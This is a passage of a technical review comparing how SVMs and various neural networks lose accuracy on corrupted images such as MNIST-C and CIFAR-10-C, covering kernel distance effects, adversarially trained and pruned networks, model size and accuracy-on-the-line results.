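*Behavioral analysis of support vector machine classifier with Gaussian kernel* (2020) describes the RBF kernel by its width σ, where γ = 1/(2σ²). Two images no further apart than σ have a similarity of at least 0.61. With γ = 0.05, σ² is 10, so turning ten black pixels white moves an image by σ. The Gaussian noise used in training puts a digit at a squared distance of about 784 × 0.01, or 7.8, from its clean original, which gives a similarity of 0.68. Impulse noise that turned 60 black pixels white would make the squared distance 60 and the similarity 0.05.

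When an image is far from all the training images, an RBF SVM's score is close to its constant term b. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) uses this to prove a theorem about images that belong to none of the known classes. The SVM answers "yes" only within a bounded region if b is negative, but answers "yes" to every image sufficiently far from the training images if b is positive.

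The change need not be sudden. Suppose a corruption adds the same amount D to the squared distance between a test image and every training image. Each similarity is then multiplied by λ = exp(−γD), and the score becomes

score = λS + b

where S is the sum of weighted similarities for the clean image. Take b = 0.3 and a clean image of the "no" class with S = −1.3, which gives a score of −1. At D = 20, the score is about −0.18 and the answer is still right. At D = 40 it is +0.12, and the SVM answers "yes". An image of the "yes" class with S = 0.7 keeps a positive score at any distance. The corruption therefore pushes all answers towards the class that b favours. Dimming had a similar effect on the toy network of the previous section.

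The stripe is probably an extreme case. If the inverted band were seven pixels wide, it would cover 196 pixels. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so inversion would change nearly every pixel in the band by almost 1, and the squared distance from the clean original would be nearly 200. At 200, the similarity is exp(−10), or about 0.00005. Training images with thick strokes in the middle would be only slightly nearer.

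The other SVM parameter, C, limits how far the coefficients can make up for this. No training image can have a coefficient larger than C, which is 5 here. At a squared distance of 200, one image therefore contributes at most 0.0002 to the score, and a thousand images contribute less than 0.25 even if all their contributions have the same sign. In practice, contributions from the two classes have opposite signs and partly cancel.

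A ten-class SVM combines the answers of several two-class SVMs, each with its own constant b. If these constants decide every two-class answer, the combined answer is the same digit for every image. The SVM's published score of 10.3% on the stripe is consistent with this. *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (Newman, Kilmer and Horesh, 2017) lists 1,032 twos among the 10,000 MNIST test digits, so a model that always answered "2" would score 10.3%. There are 1,028 sevens, so always answering "7" would give the same rounded score. The SVM's score on the stripe has a standard deviation of 0.00 across repeated runs, the only zero among its noise-trained results. Tibo and colleagues published accuracies but not individual answers, so the constant answer is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

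For a closely related model, "far" has an explicit definition. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, analyse an RBF network, which adds up weighted similarities as the SVM does but has no constant b and turns its K scores into probabilities. All K probabilities lie within ε of 1/K once the squared distance r² to the nearest training image satisfies

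r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε))

α measures how much the coefficients of any two classes differ in total. With γ = 0.05, ten classes, ε = 0.01 and α = 1,000, the threshold is 185. Making α ten times larger raises the threshold only to 231. Large coefficients therefore extend the range only slightly, because similarity falls off exponentially.

The SVM's answer is wrong because its constant is large compared with what is left of the similarities. Nearly equal probabilities do not by themselves make the answer wrong. Suppose the nearest training image of the correct class is at a squared distance of 200 and the nearest of a wrong class is at 240. Both similarities are tiny, but the first is more than seven times the second, so with equal coefficients and no constant the correct class would still win.

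The brightness result is harder to explain this way. Brightening raises the distance to all training images by roughly the same amount, which is the case where λ should matter. For 600 black background pixels, an increase of 0.1 adds about 6 to the squared distance and leaves λ at 0.74. An increase of 0.3 adds 54 and lowers λ to 0.07, and one of 0.5 lowers it below 0.001. Yet the noise-trained SVM still scored 97.7% on brightened digits. Either the brightening was mild, or the constants were so small that the remaining similarities still outweighed them. If the constants were that small, the explanation for impulse noise would be weaker, because changing 60 pixels may not reduce the similarities enough for the constants to outweigh them.

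A wider kernel would be a good test of whether distance is the main problem. With γ = 0.005, a squared distance of 200 gives a similarity of 0.37 instead of 0.00005. If distance is the main problem, this SVM should do much better on the stripe and on impulse noise, perhaps with lower clean accuracy. Tibo and colleagues tried only one γ, so their 10.3% applies to that kernel width and not to RBF SVMs in general.

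### Networks far from their training images

ReLU networks have no corresponding guarantee that they will become less confident with distance, as the RBF network does. Hein and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on a ReLU network's weights, multiplying almost any input by ever larger numbers pushes the network's confidence in some class toward 100%. This happens because the network is made of linear pieces. Once the multiplier is large enough, the input stays within one piece, where the differences between the class scores keep growing in proportion to the input.

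The theorem applies only if pixel values are unbounded, but real pixels stay between 0 and 1. On ordinary corrupted images, networks can behave rather more like the SVM. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, network predictions often drift towards a constant. That constant is often close to the best single prediction possible without using the input. They observed this on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10-C, with both convolutional networks and transformers.

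RBF-kernel classifiers are therefore not the only ones that give a constant answer on unusual images. The kernel's particular weakness is that it measures how unusual an image is by squared pixel differences, so an inverted band has a large effect even where a person can still read the digit. The noise-trained network evidently used features that the stripe left mostly intact, but its results on brightness and fog show that it is not safer on every unusual image.

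### Redrawing the images first

If distance from the training images causes most of the SVM's errors, bringing corrupted images closer to ordinary digits should remove most of those errors without changing the SVM. The clean autoencoder does roughly this. Its decoder has learned to produce only clean digits and receives only 128 numbers about each image, so its output omits much of the scattered noise and haze.

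With the autoencoder in front of it, the SVM's average over the 15 corruptions rose from 67.8% to 79.5%. The SVM was unchanged, and neither it nor the autoencoder was trained on corrupted digits. On impulse noise, this SVM scored 92.6%, compared with 25.4% for the noise-trained SVM. On fog, the scores were 94.2% and 58.8%. The two SVMs also had different training data, but noise training changed the SVM's average so little that the autoencoder is the likelier cause of these large differences.

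With the autoencoder placed before it, the SVM matches the network on most corruptions. It is ahead by four points on impulse noise, one on glass blur and a fraction of a point on fog. Both models average 93.0% on the 11 corruptions other than stripe, translation, scale and Canny edges, so the entire difference between their overall averages comes from those four.

On the 11 corruptions, the choice between an SVM and a convolutional network as the final classifier hardly matters once both receive redrawn images. Performance there depends instead on the representation, meaning the features that reach the classifier. The doubt about the network's duplicate columns applies here too. If its autoencoder scores are really those of the plain network, then the SVM with redrawn images matched a network that received the original ones. That would still be informative, but it would be a different result.

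The SVM with an autoencoder in front of it is larger and more complicated than the network classifier, so its results don't show that a simple model did as well as a complex one. The autoencoder is itself a convolutional network with about seven million parameters, several times as many as the network classifier has.

Both models still perform poorly on striped digits after the autoencoder redraws them. The SVM scores 22.4% and the network 33.3%, if that figure is right. The autoencoder was trained on clean digits and never had to encode a broad white band, so there is no reason to expect it to draw the correct digit. Its results also varied more between runs on the stripe than on any other corruption.

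### Strokes in the wrong place

The two models differ more clearly on translation, scale and Canny edges. When both receive the clean autoencoder's output, the SVM trails the network by 29 points on translated digits, 27 on rescaled ones and 21 on Canny edges. A shifted digit already looks like a digit, so making the image more digit-like does not help the SVM, which still compares each pixel with the pixel at the same position in the training images.

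Suppose a 1 is a vertical stroke two pixels wide and 20 tall. If it shifts three pixels sideways, it no longer overlaps its old position. Forty pixels go dark and forty others light up, so the squared distance from the original is 80 and the similarity is 0.02. A blank image would be closer to the original, with a squared distance of 40 and a similarity of 0.14. A training image of a 4 or a 9 with a stroke where the 1 now lies may be closer to the shifted 1 than any of the centred 1s are, which would push the SVM towards the wrong answer.

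People who worked with MNIST noticed this dependence on position long before MNIST-C. LeCun notes in *MNIST handwritten digit database* that some "template-based methods", a category that includes SVMs and nearest-neighbour classifiers, make fewer errors when digits are centred by bounding box instead of centre of mass. Even tiny misplacements can affect accuracy. *Cold Case* (2019), a reconstruction of how MNIST was made, found a rounding error in the step that centres the digits. Training on correctly centred digits gave substantially worse results on the standard test set, which contains the error.

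Rotation and shear also move strokes, but the SVM trails the network by less than three points on either. Both can leave pixels near the middle of the digit nearly in place and move mainly the outer ones, while a translation moves every stroke by the full amount. The severity Mu and Gilmer chose for each corruption also affects the comparison, so these numbers do not show that SVMs tolerate rotation better than translation in general.

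Canny edge detection keeps the outline of a stroke but darkens the inside, so a thick stroke loses much of its overlap with the filled strokes in the training images. The autoencoder seems to repair some of this loss, since the SVM scored 60.4% on the autoencoder's output, compared with 34.4% for the noise-trained version. The convolutional network can respond to the edges of a stroke whether or not it is filled, which may explain its score of 81.5%.

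The network did better than the SVM on shifted digits, but at 52.5% accuracy it still misread almost half of them. Convolution and pooling partly protected it against shifts, while the SVM had almost no protection.

### Showing the autoencoder corrupted digits

Tibo and colleagues then gave the autoencoders unlabelled examples of the corruptions. They trained two autoencoders together, one on clean digits and one on corrupted digits, with a shared encoder and separate decoders, a design borrowed from deepfake software. To repair a corrupted digit, they passed it through the encoder and then through the decoder trained on clean digits. The training data did not pair corrupted digits with clean versions of the same digits.

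This worked very well for both models on the stripe. The SVM's accuracy rose from 22.4% to 77.9% with 128 striped examples, 92.1% with 1,024 and 94.5% with 30,000. The network reached 93.5% with 30,000, slightly less than the SVM, which had given every striped image the same answer when it was trained on noise.

Small numbers of examples sometimes lowered accuracy. With 128 examples of impulse noise, the SVM fell from 92.6% to 63.7%, and it needed 30,000 to exceed its starting accuracy. On Canny edges, it fell from 60.4% to 44.3% with 128 examples, then rose to about 70% with more.

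Adding shifted examples did not improve the SVM's accuracy on translated digits, which was 23.5% with none and 21.0% with 30,000. A likely reason is that the encoder must pass on each shifted digit's position, which varies from image to image, so that the second decoder can redraw the digit where it was. Nothing in the training makes the clean decoder move the digit back to the centre. The stripe, by contrast, is in the same place on every striped digit, so the decoder for striped digits can learn to add it without information from the encoder.

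With 30,000 examples per corruption and a separate pair of autoencoders for each, the network averages 92.3% over the 15 corruptions and the SVM 87.1%. (The paper's formula for the number of clean training images gives a negative number at this setting, so the exact mix of training images is uncertain.) Translation, scale and Canny edges account for 93% of the remaining gap. These scores do not come from the doubtful columns, so they are better evidence that the SVM's lasting disadvantage comes mostly from where the strokes lie and how they are filled in. A single pair of autoencoders trained on all 15 corruptions gave 91.6% for the network and 84.5% for the SVM. The SVM still scored only 22.9% on shifted digits.

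## Small networks that differ in training or size

Tibo and colleagues trained a convolutional network and an SVM with added noise, and the network beat the SVM on corrupted digits by 19 points on average. This gap is evidence about networks and SVMs in general only if networks differ from one another by less than that.

### Six networks with similar clean accuracy

In 2019, Mu and Gilmer compared six models on MNIST-C. All six are neural networks, and all score above 98% on clean digits.

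- *Plain* is the convolutional network from the earlier sections, which trained on clean digits only.
- *PGD-1* is a different convolutional network, which trained on worst-case perturbations. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds these by changing the pixels in small steps that raise the network's loss, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.
- *PGD-2* trained against the same kind of search but has another architecture.
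- *GAN* has the architecture of PGD-2, but a second network learned to generate the perturbations it trained on.
- *Capsule* groups its units into small vectors, which are meant to encode the position and orientation of a part as well as its presence.
- *Generative* is a model that Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, proposed. It learns what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose learned model best reproduces the image.

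| Accuracy (%) | Plain | PGD-1 | PGD-2 | GAN | Capsule | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Brightness | 97.3 | 44.6 | 10.4 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 98.1 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 65.2 | 50.1 | 62.3 | 16.3 | 52.1 |
| Stripe | 91.5 | 62.5 | 80.2 | 76.3 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2 | 57.5 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 85.5 | 97.1 |
| Zigzag | 91.8 | 70.1 | 76.0 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
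| Canny edges | 67.2 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 62.8 |
| Translate | 56.3 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 63.7 | 50.2 |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 90.7 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 76.1 | 81.4 |

The published averages, which include the clean digits, are 91.2% for the plain network, 79% to 81% for the three networks trained on worst-case perturbations, 77.6% for the capsule network and 82.5% for the generative model.

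The plain network has the highest average, but it is the best of the six on only four of the 15 corruptions. On Canny edges, it is second worst, 15 points behind the GAN network. On brightness, the best score is 98.1% and the worst is 10.4%, about the same as guessing. On the eight corruptions that the table omits, the six models score within 12 points of one another.

The capsule network has the lowest average accuracy, but PGD-2 has the worst relative corruption error, at 579% with the plain network as the baseline. More than half of that 579% comes from brightness, where the plain network lost only 1.9 points.

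On eight of the 15 corruptions, including brightness, fog and zigzag, the spread among these six networks is wider than the gap between the noise-trained SVM and the noise-trained network. The comparison is slightly biased toward this result, since six models will usually cover a wider range than two. Still, a loss of 20 or 30 points on brightness is not evidence of a difference between linear classifiers and neural networks. On translation and scale, however, the SVM scored at least 18 points below the worst of the six networks, even when it received digits redrawn by an autoencoder.

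### Learned thresholds

The pixel thresholding mentioned in the worked example explains part of the loss in the three networks that trained on worst-case perturbations. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced the training method behind PGD-1, examined the first layer of such networks on MNIST. Of its 32 filters, the trained networks used only three, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Together with its bias and the ReLU, such a filter computes

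output = max(0, αx − β)

where x is one pixel and α and β are constants. The output stays at zero until the pixel exceeds β/α. The later layers therefore receive three copies of the digit, each cut off at a different brightness.

Rounding each pixel to black or white loses little on clean MNIST digits, as a histogram of pixel values in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) confirms. If a model rounds at a threshold of 0.5, an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 or lower a white one only to 0.7, and rounding removes both changes. The model resists any change of up to about 0.5 per pixel. Schott and colleagues found that the leading robust network of the time did not do much better than rounding.

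Corruptions can exceed that limit. If brightening raises the background above the threshold, the background passes through with the stroke, and much of the contrast between them is lost. No threshold can filter out the white dots of impulse noise, and the three networks scored between 50% and 58% on it. On shot noise, which leaves the background black, all three scored between 98.0% and 98.4%, as did the plain network.

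Thresholding cannot fully explain these results. The capsule network did not train on worst-case perturbations, yet it scored 19.7% on brightness and 16.3% on fog. Thresholding also doesn't explain why the three networks beat the plain one on Canny edges by 12 points or more. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes a network with the thresholds and the other observed features built in by hand. A simple PGD search could still fool it on every test image, so the trained networks' resistance involved more than those features.

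The PGD-2 and GAN networks allow the cleanest comparison of training methods because they share an architecture. Changing the source of the perturbations raised accuracy from 10.4% to 31.0% on brightness and from 50.1% to 62.3% on fog. Their scores on the other 13 corruptions differ by at most about six percentage points. The plain network differs from all the others in both architecture and training, so its lead over them could come from either or both.

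The harm from training on worst-case perturbations may be specific to MNIST. Pixel values in photographs are not concentrated at two extremes, so a network cannot gain as much by thresholding them. Mu and Gilmer note that earlier researchers found that such training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

The generative model, though built from neural networks, fails in a pattern closer to the SVM's. It did very well on brightness, badly on the stripe, and worst of the six on translation and Canny edges. If it compares a generated digit with the image by squared pixel differences, as such models often do, the stripe's inverted band would dominate the comparison, much as it dominates the distance in an RBF kernel. The impulse noise results don't fit this explanation, since the generative model scored 97.1% and the noise-trained SVM 25.4%.

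### One architecture, two results

Tibo and colleagues also trained the plain architecture on clean digits, from five random starting points. Their networks were about as accurate on clean digits as Mu and Gilmer's original, at 99.1% against 99.2%. On the stripe corruption, the new networks scored 33.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, whereas Mu and Gilmer had reported 91.5%. The new networks did better on Canny edges, at 81.2% against 67.2%, but nine points worse on motion blur. Tibo and colleagues misquote Mu and Gilmer's average as 91.91% instead of 91.21%.

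Random starting points alone are unlikely to explain the 58-point difference on the stripe, which is almost 13 times the standard deviation across the five runs. Something else must have differed, such as the optimiser, the number of passes through the data or the scaling of the pixels. Mu and Gilmer point to a model definition but do not give its training settings.

As the previous section noted, the 33.8% may belong to networks that received images redrawn by an autoencoder. If so, the failed replication is a copying error and the stripe result may be repeatable. The published figures don't settle whether this happened. But the architecture's behaviour varies widely even without the doubtful column. On brightness, Mu and Gilmer's network and the noise-trained network differ by 22 points, about as much as the noise-trained network and the noise-trained SVM do.

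A large test set does not reduce the variation between training runs. With 10,000 test digits and an accuracy of 33.8%, the standard error from the choice of digits is about 0.5 points, but the standard deviation between training runs was about 4.5 points, nine times as large. If two models both vary this much, it would take about 13 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference between them. The number of runs needed depends heavily on the corruption. On shot noise, the five runs had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so one run of each model would be enough.

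*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same problem well beyond digits, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The test is to retrain a model after changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed, check that its ordinary test accuracy stays the same, and then compare the copies on harder data. In all four fields, copies that looked equivalent on ordinary data got worse by different amounts on the harder tests. The training data and the clean accuracy did not determine which of several solutions a training run would find.

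Variation between seeds weakens claims that one model beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that 86% of the medical-image classification papers examined had more than a 5% probability of a false claim of superiority. That estimate did not include variation between seeds. In simulations that included it, researchers needed more evidence to claim superiority.

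Mu and Gilmer give one accuracy per model and corruption, with no spread across runs. Some of their findings are still fairly secure because several networks show them. All three networks trained on worst-case perturbations lost more than 40 points on impulse noise, and four networks with three different architectures scored below 45% on brightness. The capsule network's 16.3% on fog, the generative model's 24.4% on the stripe, and the plain network's 91.5% on the stripe each come from a single network. To our knowledge, the 91.5% is the only one of these results that anyone has challenged, and it is safer to read it as a result about one training recipe than about small convolutional networks.

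### Larger versions of the same network

Changing only a network's size should be a simpler experiment than changing its training. The best-known early results come from photographs and networks much larger than those used on MNIST. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested the following networks on their corrupted version of ImageNet. Both corruption measures are percentages of AlexNet's value, and the number in a network's name is its number of layers.

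| Network | Clean error (%) | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
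| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

In the VGG and ResNet families, the larger network made fewer mistakes on corrupted images than the smaller one, but corruption reduced its accuracy by about as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. In the DenseNet and ResNeXt families, the larger network also lost less accuracy, and its relative corruption error was about eight points lower in both families.

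Parameter count does not explain the differences in robustness between network families. DenseNet-121 has about 8 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 26 million, but DenseNet-121 lost less accuracy on corrupted images, though its error on clean images was slightly higher. SqueezeNet, which has about a fiftieth of AlexNet's parameters, is limited evidence that small networks are fragile, because almost half of its extra loss relative to AlexNet came from JPEG compression, where it lost 2.3 times as much accuracy. The two networks lost nearly equal amounts on fog, contrast and brightness.

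Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested CondenseNets, which save parameters by removing many of their connections. One had a clean error of 26.3% and a corruption error of 80.8, and a smaller one had 28.9% and 84.6. They judged these networks slightly less robust than larger ones of similar accuracy. The comparison with DenseNet-121 supports this, but VGG-19 with normalisation layers, though far larger than the first CondenseNet, did slightly worse on corrupted images, with a clean error of 25.8% and a corruption error of 81.6.

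In *CNS-Bench*, a more recent benchmark, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate size from clean accuracy. They used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with 14 gradually increasing changes, such as snow, fog, a cartoon style or a pencil sketch, and tested more than 40 classifiers on them. Among five sizes of DeiT3, a vision transformer, relative corruption error fell from 75% of AlexNet's for the smallest (22 million parameters) to 58% for the largest (632 million). The trend was less regular among ResNets, where the 34-layer network did better than the 50-layer one.

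Larger models tend to have higher clean accuracy, so Dünkel and colleagues removed the part of the trend that clean accuracy could predict. In the DeiT3 family, the remaining correlation between size and accuracy on changed images was −0.358. They concluded that the larger models did better because of their higher clean accuracy rather than their extra parameters.

That conclusion depends on what counts as clean accuracy. The smallest DeiT3 scored 81.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the largest scored 85.1%. Both scored 92% on the benchmark's own generated images with no added change, but at the strongest change the smallest fell to 77% and the largest to 81%. On the generated images, therefore, the larger model lost less accuracy from the same starting point. Five sizes from one family are also very few for this kind of estimate. The result is good evidence that clean accuracy explains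 some of the benefit of size, but weaker evidence that it explains all of it. The changes include art styles and realistic weather, so the finding may not apply to shifted or striped digits.

### Pruned networks

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting many of its weights to zero. Early studies suggested that this reduced robustness even when accuracy on clean images stayed high. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, cite an experiment in which a pruned ResNet-50 lost as much as 40% of its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images but stayed accurate on clean ones.

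They suspected that the method of pruning was to blame, and tested six methods on five architectures, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights. They trained every combination five times on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. The methods fall into three groups:

- Traditional pruning removes small weights during or after training and lets the remaining ones adjust.
- Rewinding trains the network, prunes it, and then repeats the training from an earlier point in the schedule. One version also returns the surviving weights to their early values.
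- Pruning at initialisation never trains the weights at all. It starts from a random network and searches for connections whose removal improves accuracy.

As in the earlier studies, traditional pruning lowered accuracy on corrupted images, especially when it removed most of the weights. Rewinding moderately improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Pruning at initialisation gave the largest gains on corrupted images, even in some cases where clean accuracy fell slightly below that of the full network. The number of remaining weights did not determine the result, since one pruned network could be more accurate than the unpruned network on corrupted images while another with the same architecture and the same share of weights removed was less accurate.

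CIFAR-10-C might happen to favour some methods, so Diffenderfer and colleagues also added wave patterns to the images, one spatial frequency at a time. In one convolutional architecture with 80% of its weights removed, traditional pruning raised the error rate by up to 10 percentage points at some frequencies, while pruning at initialisation lowered it at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 points.

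These gains depended on having a large enough network to prune. At very high pruning rates, pruning at initialisation worked better in the larger versions of each architecture. The experiments therefore don't show that a small network does well if it is trained from scratch at its final size. Diffenderfer and colleagues also offer a theorem that, for any given trained network, a sufficiently large random network very probably contains a pruned network that closely approximates it. The pruned network can be about as robust as the trained one, but the theorem doesn't explain why it would be *more* robust. They say they do not know why only some methods produced the improvement.

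### A theory of size under shift

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, prove that larger models lose less accuracy in one simplified setting. Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and testing while the rule that links inputs to answers stays the same. Their model is a network with one hidden layer:

prediction = a · σ(Wx/√n₀)

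Here x is a list of n₀ inputs, W contains random weights for n₁ hidden units, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training leaves W fixed and chooses only the output weights a, by least squares with an optional penalty on large weights.

The proofs need strong assumptions. Inputs follow a normal distribution whose variances and correlations differ between training and testing. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs with randomly chosen weights, and noise is added to it during training. The number of inputs, the number of hidden units and the number m of training examples grow without limit, in fixed proportions. Error means squared error, not the share of wrong labels.

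Ordinary linear regression shows what makes a shift hard in this setting. With more examples than inputs, its expected test error is

error = σ_ε² × n₀/(m − n₀ − 1) × average of rᵢ/λᵢ

where σ_ε² is the variance of the noise in the training answers, λᵢ is how much the training inputs vary in direction i, and rᵢ is how much the test inputs vary in the same direction. Without a shift, every ratio is 1. Now suppose that the training variance is 2 in a third of the directions and 0.5 in the rest, while the test variance is 1 everywhere. The total variance is unchanged, but the average ratio is (1/3)(1/2) + (2/3)(2), or 1.5, and the error rises by half. The model learned little about the directions that hardly varied in training, and the test depends on them more.

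For the network, size enters through n₁/m, the number of hidden units per training example. The error has a peak near n₁ = m, where the model has just enough freedom to fit every training answer exactly. Beyond the peak, and without a penalty on the weights, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that adding hidden units never widens the gap between the errors on a harder and an easier shift, provided that the overall variance of the inputs stays the same. They also prove that the two errors lie on a straight line as the size changes:

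shifted error = E₀ + slope × unshifted error

For a hard shift, the slope is at least 1. If E₀ = 0.1 and the slope is 1.5, a model with an unshifted error of 0.4 has a shifted error of 0.7, and a larger model with an unshifted error of 0.2 has a shifted error of 0.4. The shift raises the smaller model's error by 0.3 and the larger model's by 0.2. The larger model is more robust in the sense that its error rises less, but it has no *effective* robustness, because its shifted error is what the line predicts from its unshifted error, regardless of its size. Dünkel and colleagues report this pattern for DeiT3.

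A small network's position on this theory's scale depends on whether we count hidden units or trained weights, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. The two counts are equal in the random-feature model, where each hidden unit has exactly one trained weight, but they differ in an ordinary network. The plain MNIST network, for example, was trained on about 60,000 images. Counting its 128 fully connected hidden units would put it far below the peak, where the proofs about the gap and the straight line do not apply, while counting its more than one million trained weights would put it far above.

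Corruptions also break the theory's assumption that the correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs. Under that assumption, adding noise to an input changes its correct answer, whereas the correct answer for a noisy photograph of a dog is still "dog". Noise resembles a hard shift in that it adds as much variance to the weak directions as to the strong ones, but the theorem does not cover it. Tripuraneni and colleagues mention translation as a shift whose effect depends strongly on the model, hurting fully connected networks much more than convolutional ones. Their random features have no convolutional structure, so they cannot reproduce that difference.

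Many pairs of shifts have no fixed order of difficulty, because they increase the variance in some weak directions and reduce it in others. For these pairs, changing the number of hidden units or the nonlinear function can reverse which shift causes more error, even within this very simple family of models.

The other result is that, in models with fewer hidden units than training examples, the best penalty on large weights was much stronger for a hard shift than for unshifted data. In very large models, the best penalty was almost the same for both. Tuning every model on clean images, as is usual, may therefore put the smaller ones at a disadvantage on shifted images, and part of the apparent effect of size would then come from too weak a penalty.

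## Classical models and deep networks on corrupted CIFAR-10

Tripuraneni and colleagues derived a straight line relating the errors of random-feature models of different sizes. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) found similar lines among a much more varied set of real classifiers. Unlike the MNIST experiments, their study tested linear classifiers on raw pixels alongside convolutional networks trained on the same images.

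The classical models included:

- SVMs with linear, Gaussian (RBF) and polynomial kernels
- logistic regression and ridge regression, which are both linear in the pixels (ridge regression fits the labels by least squares, with a penalty on the squared weights)
- nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training images
- random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees
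- random-feature models, the type that Tripuraneni and colleagues analysed.

The linear models, nearest neighbours and forests were trained directly on the pixels, with each pixel rescaled to mean zero and variance one over the training set. The networks ranged from small MobileNets to ResNets with 101 layers. Miller and colleagues trained 1,895 classifiers on CIFAR-10, counting different settings of the same model separately.

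### The probit plot

Each model is one point on a plot, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and corrupted accuracy on the vertical axis. Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p by Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse of the function Φ from the worked example. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches both ends of the range, so the step from 95% to 99% is nearly three times as long as the step from 50% to 60%.

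On these axes, the models tested on foggy images lie almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.990 over 790 models. R² is the share of the variation in corrupted accuracy, measured on the probit scale, that the line accounts for. It is 0.940 for brightness, over 519 models, and only 0.44 for Gaussian noise. The square root of 1 − R² is easier to interpret because it gives the typical distance from the line as a fraction of the models' overall spread. That fraction is 10% for fog, 24% for brightness and 75% for noise.

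Miller and colleagues show eight corruptions for which classical models and networks fall on the same line, with an R² of about 0.94 or more for each: fog, brightness, saturation, snow, frost, spatter, elastic transformation and defocus blur. Grouped by effect on the pixels, the eight include all the corruptions that add marks, three of the four that change brightness, contrast or colour, only one of the seven that smooth the image or lose detail, and none of the four kinds of noise.

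For these eight corruptions, the choice between a linear SVM and a convolutional network therefore has little effect on corrupted accuracy except through clean accuracy. Changing a model's settings also moves it along the line rather than off it. For fog, Miller and colleagues varied the penalty in ridge regression from 10⁻⁶ to 10¹⁰, the number of random features from 1 to 16,384, and the depth, learning rate and weight penalty of ResNets. They also tested ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained all three kinds of model on as few as 1,000 images. The R² stayed above 0.99 across these changes. The partly trained networks have low clean accuracy, so they fill the gap between the classical models and the fully trained networks, where the line would otherwise be partly guesswork.

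A line can have a high R² over such a wide range of accuracy and still rank similar models incorrectly. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data, shows a case where a few very inaccurate models produced a high R² even though the ranking was poor. The fog result covers hundreds of models, so a few outliers can't explain it, but the line is better evidence for comparing a ridge classifier with a ResNet than for comparing two ResNets whose accuracy differs by half a point.

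The line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under fog also fails to carry over to MNIST-C. The six networks that Mu and Gilmer tested had similar clean accuracy, but their accuracy on fog ranged from 16.3% to 91.7%. Several of the six had unusual training or architectures, and Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture to models that learn by minimising error on the original training data. They also state it separately for particular pairs of datasets. The finding therefore applies to fog on CIFAR-10 photographs and ordinary training, and does not justify predicting a model's response to fog from its clean accuracy in general.

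Their results do not settle how linear models and networks compare under noise. Their corruption-by-corruption comparison of CIFAR-10 with ImageNet covers only neural networks. They found that many corruptions give a straighter line on ImageNet but do not explain why. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, report that networks with clean accuracies of 92% to 95% scored from 10% to 50% on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. The worst of these networks did no better than guessing, so even a weak classifier would beat them if the noise did not reduce its accuracy.

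### Raw drops and effective robustness

When models lie on a line relating clean accuracy to corrupted accuracy, the number of percentage points each one loses can be misleading. For example, if a two-class task has a probit line through zero with a slope of 0.7, each model's corrupted accuracy is Φ(0.7 × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)).

| Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
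| 60% | 57.0% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 |

All four models respond to the corruption in exactly the same way, and the drop varies only because their clean accuracies differ. Someone who compared only the first and third rows might conclude that the weak model is more than twice as robust, while someone who compared the third and fourth might conclude that better models are more robust. Relative corruption error has the same problem because it is a ratio of drops. With the 60% model as the baseline, the 95% model would score about 250%.

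*Effective robustness* removes this effect by measuring a model's height above the line:

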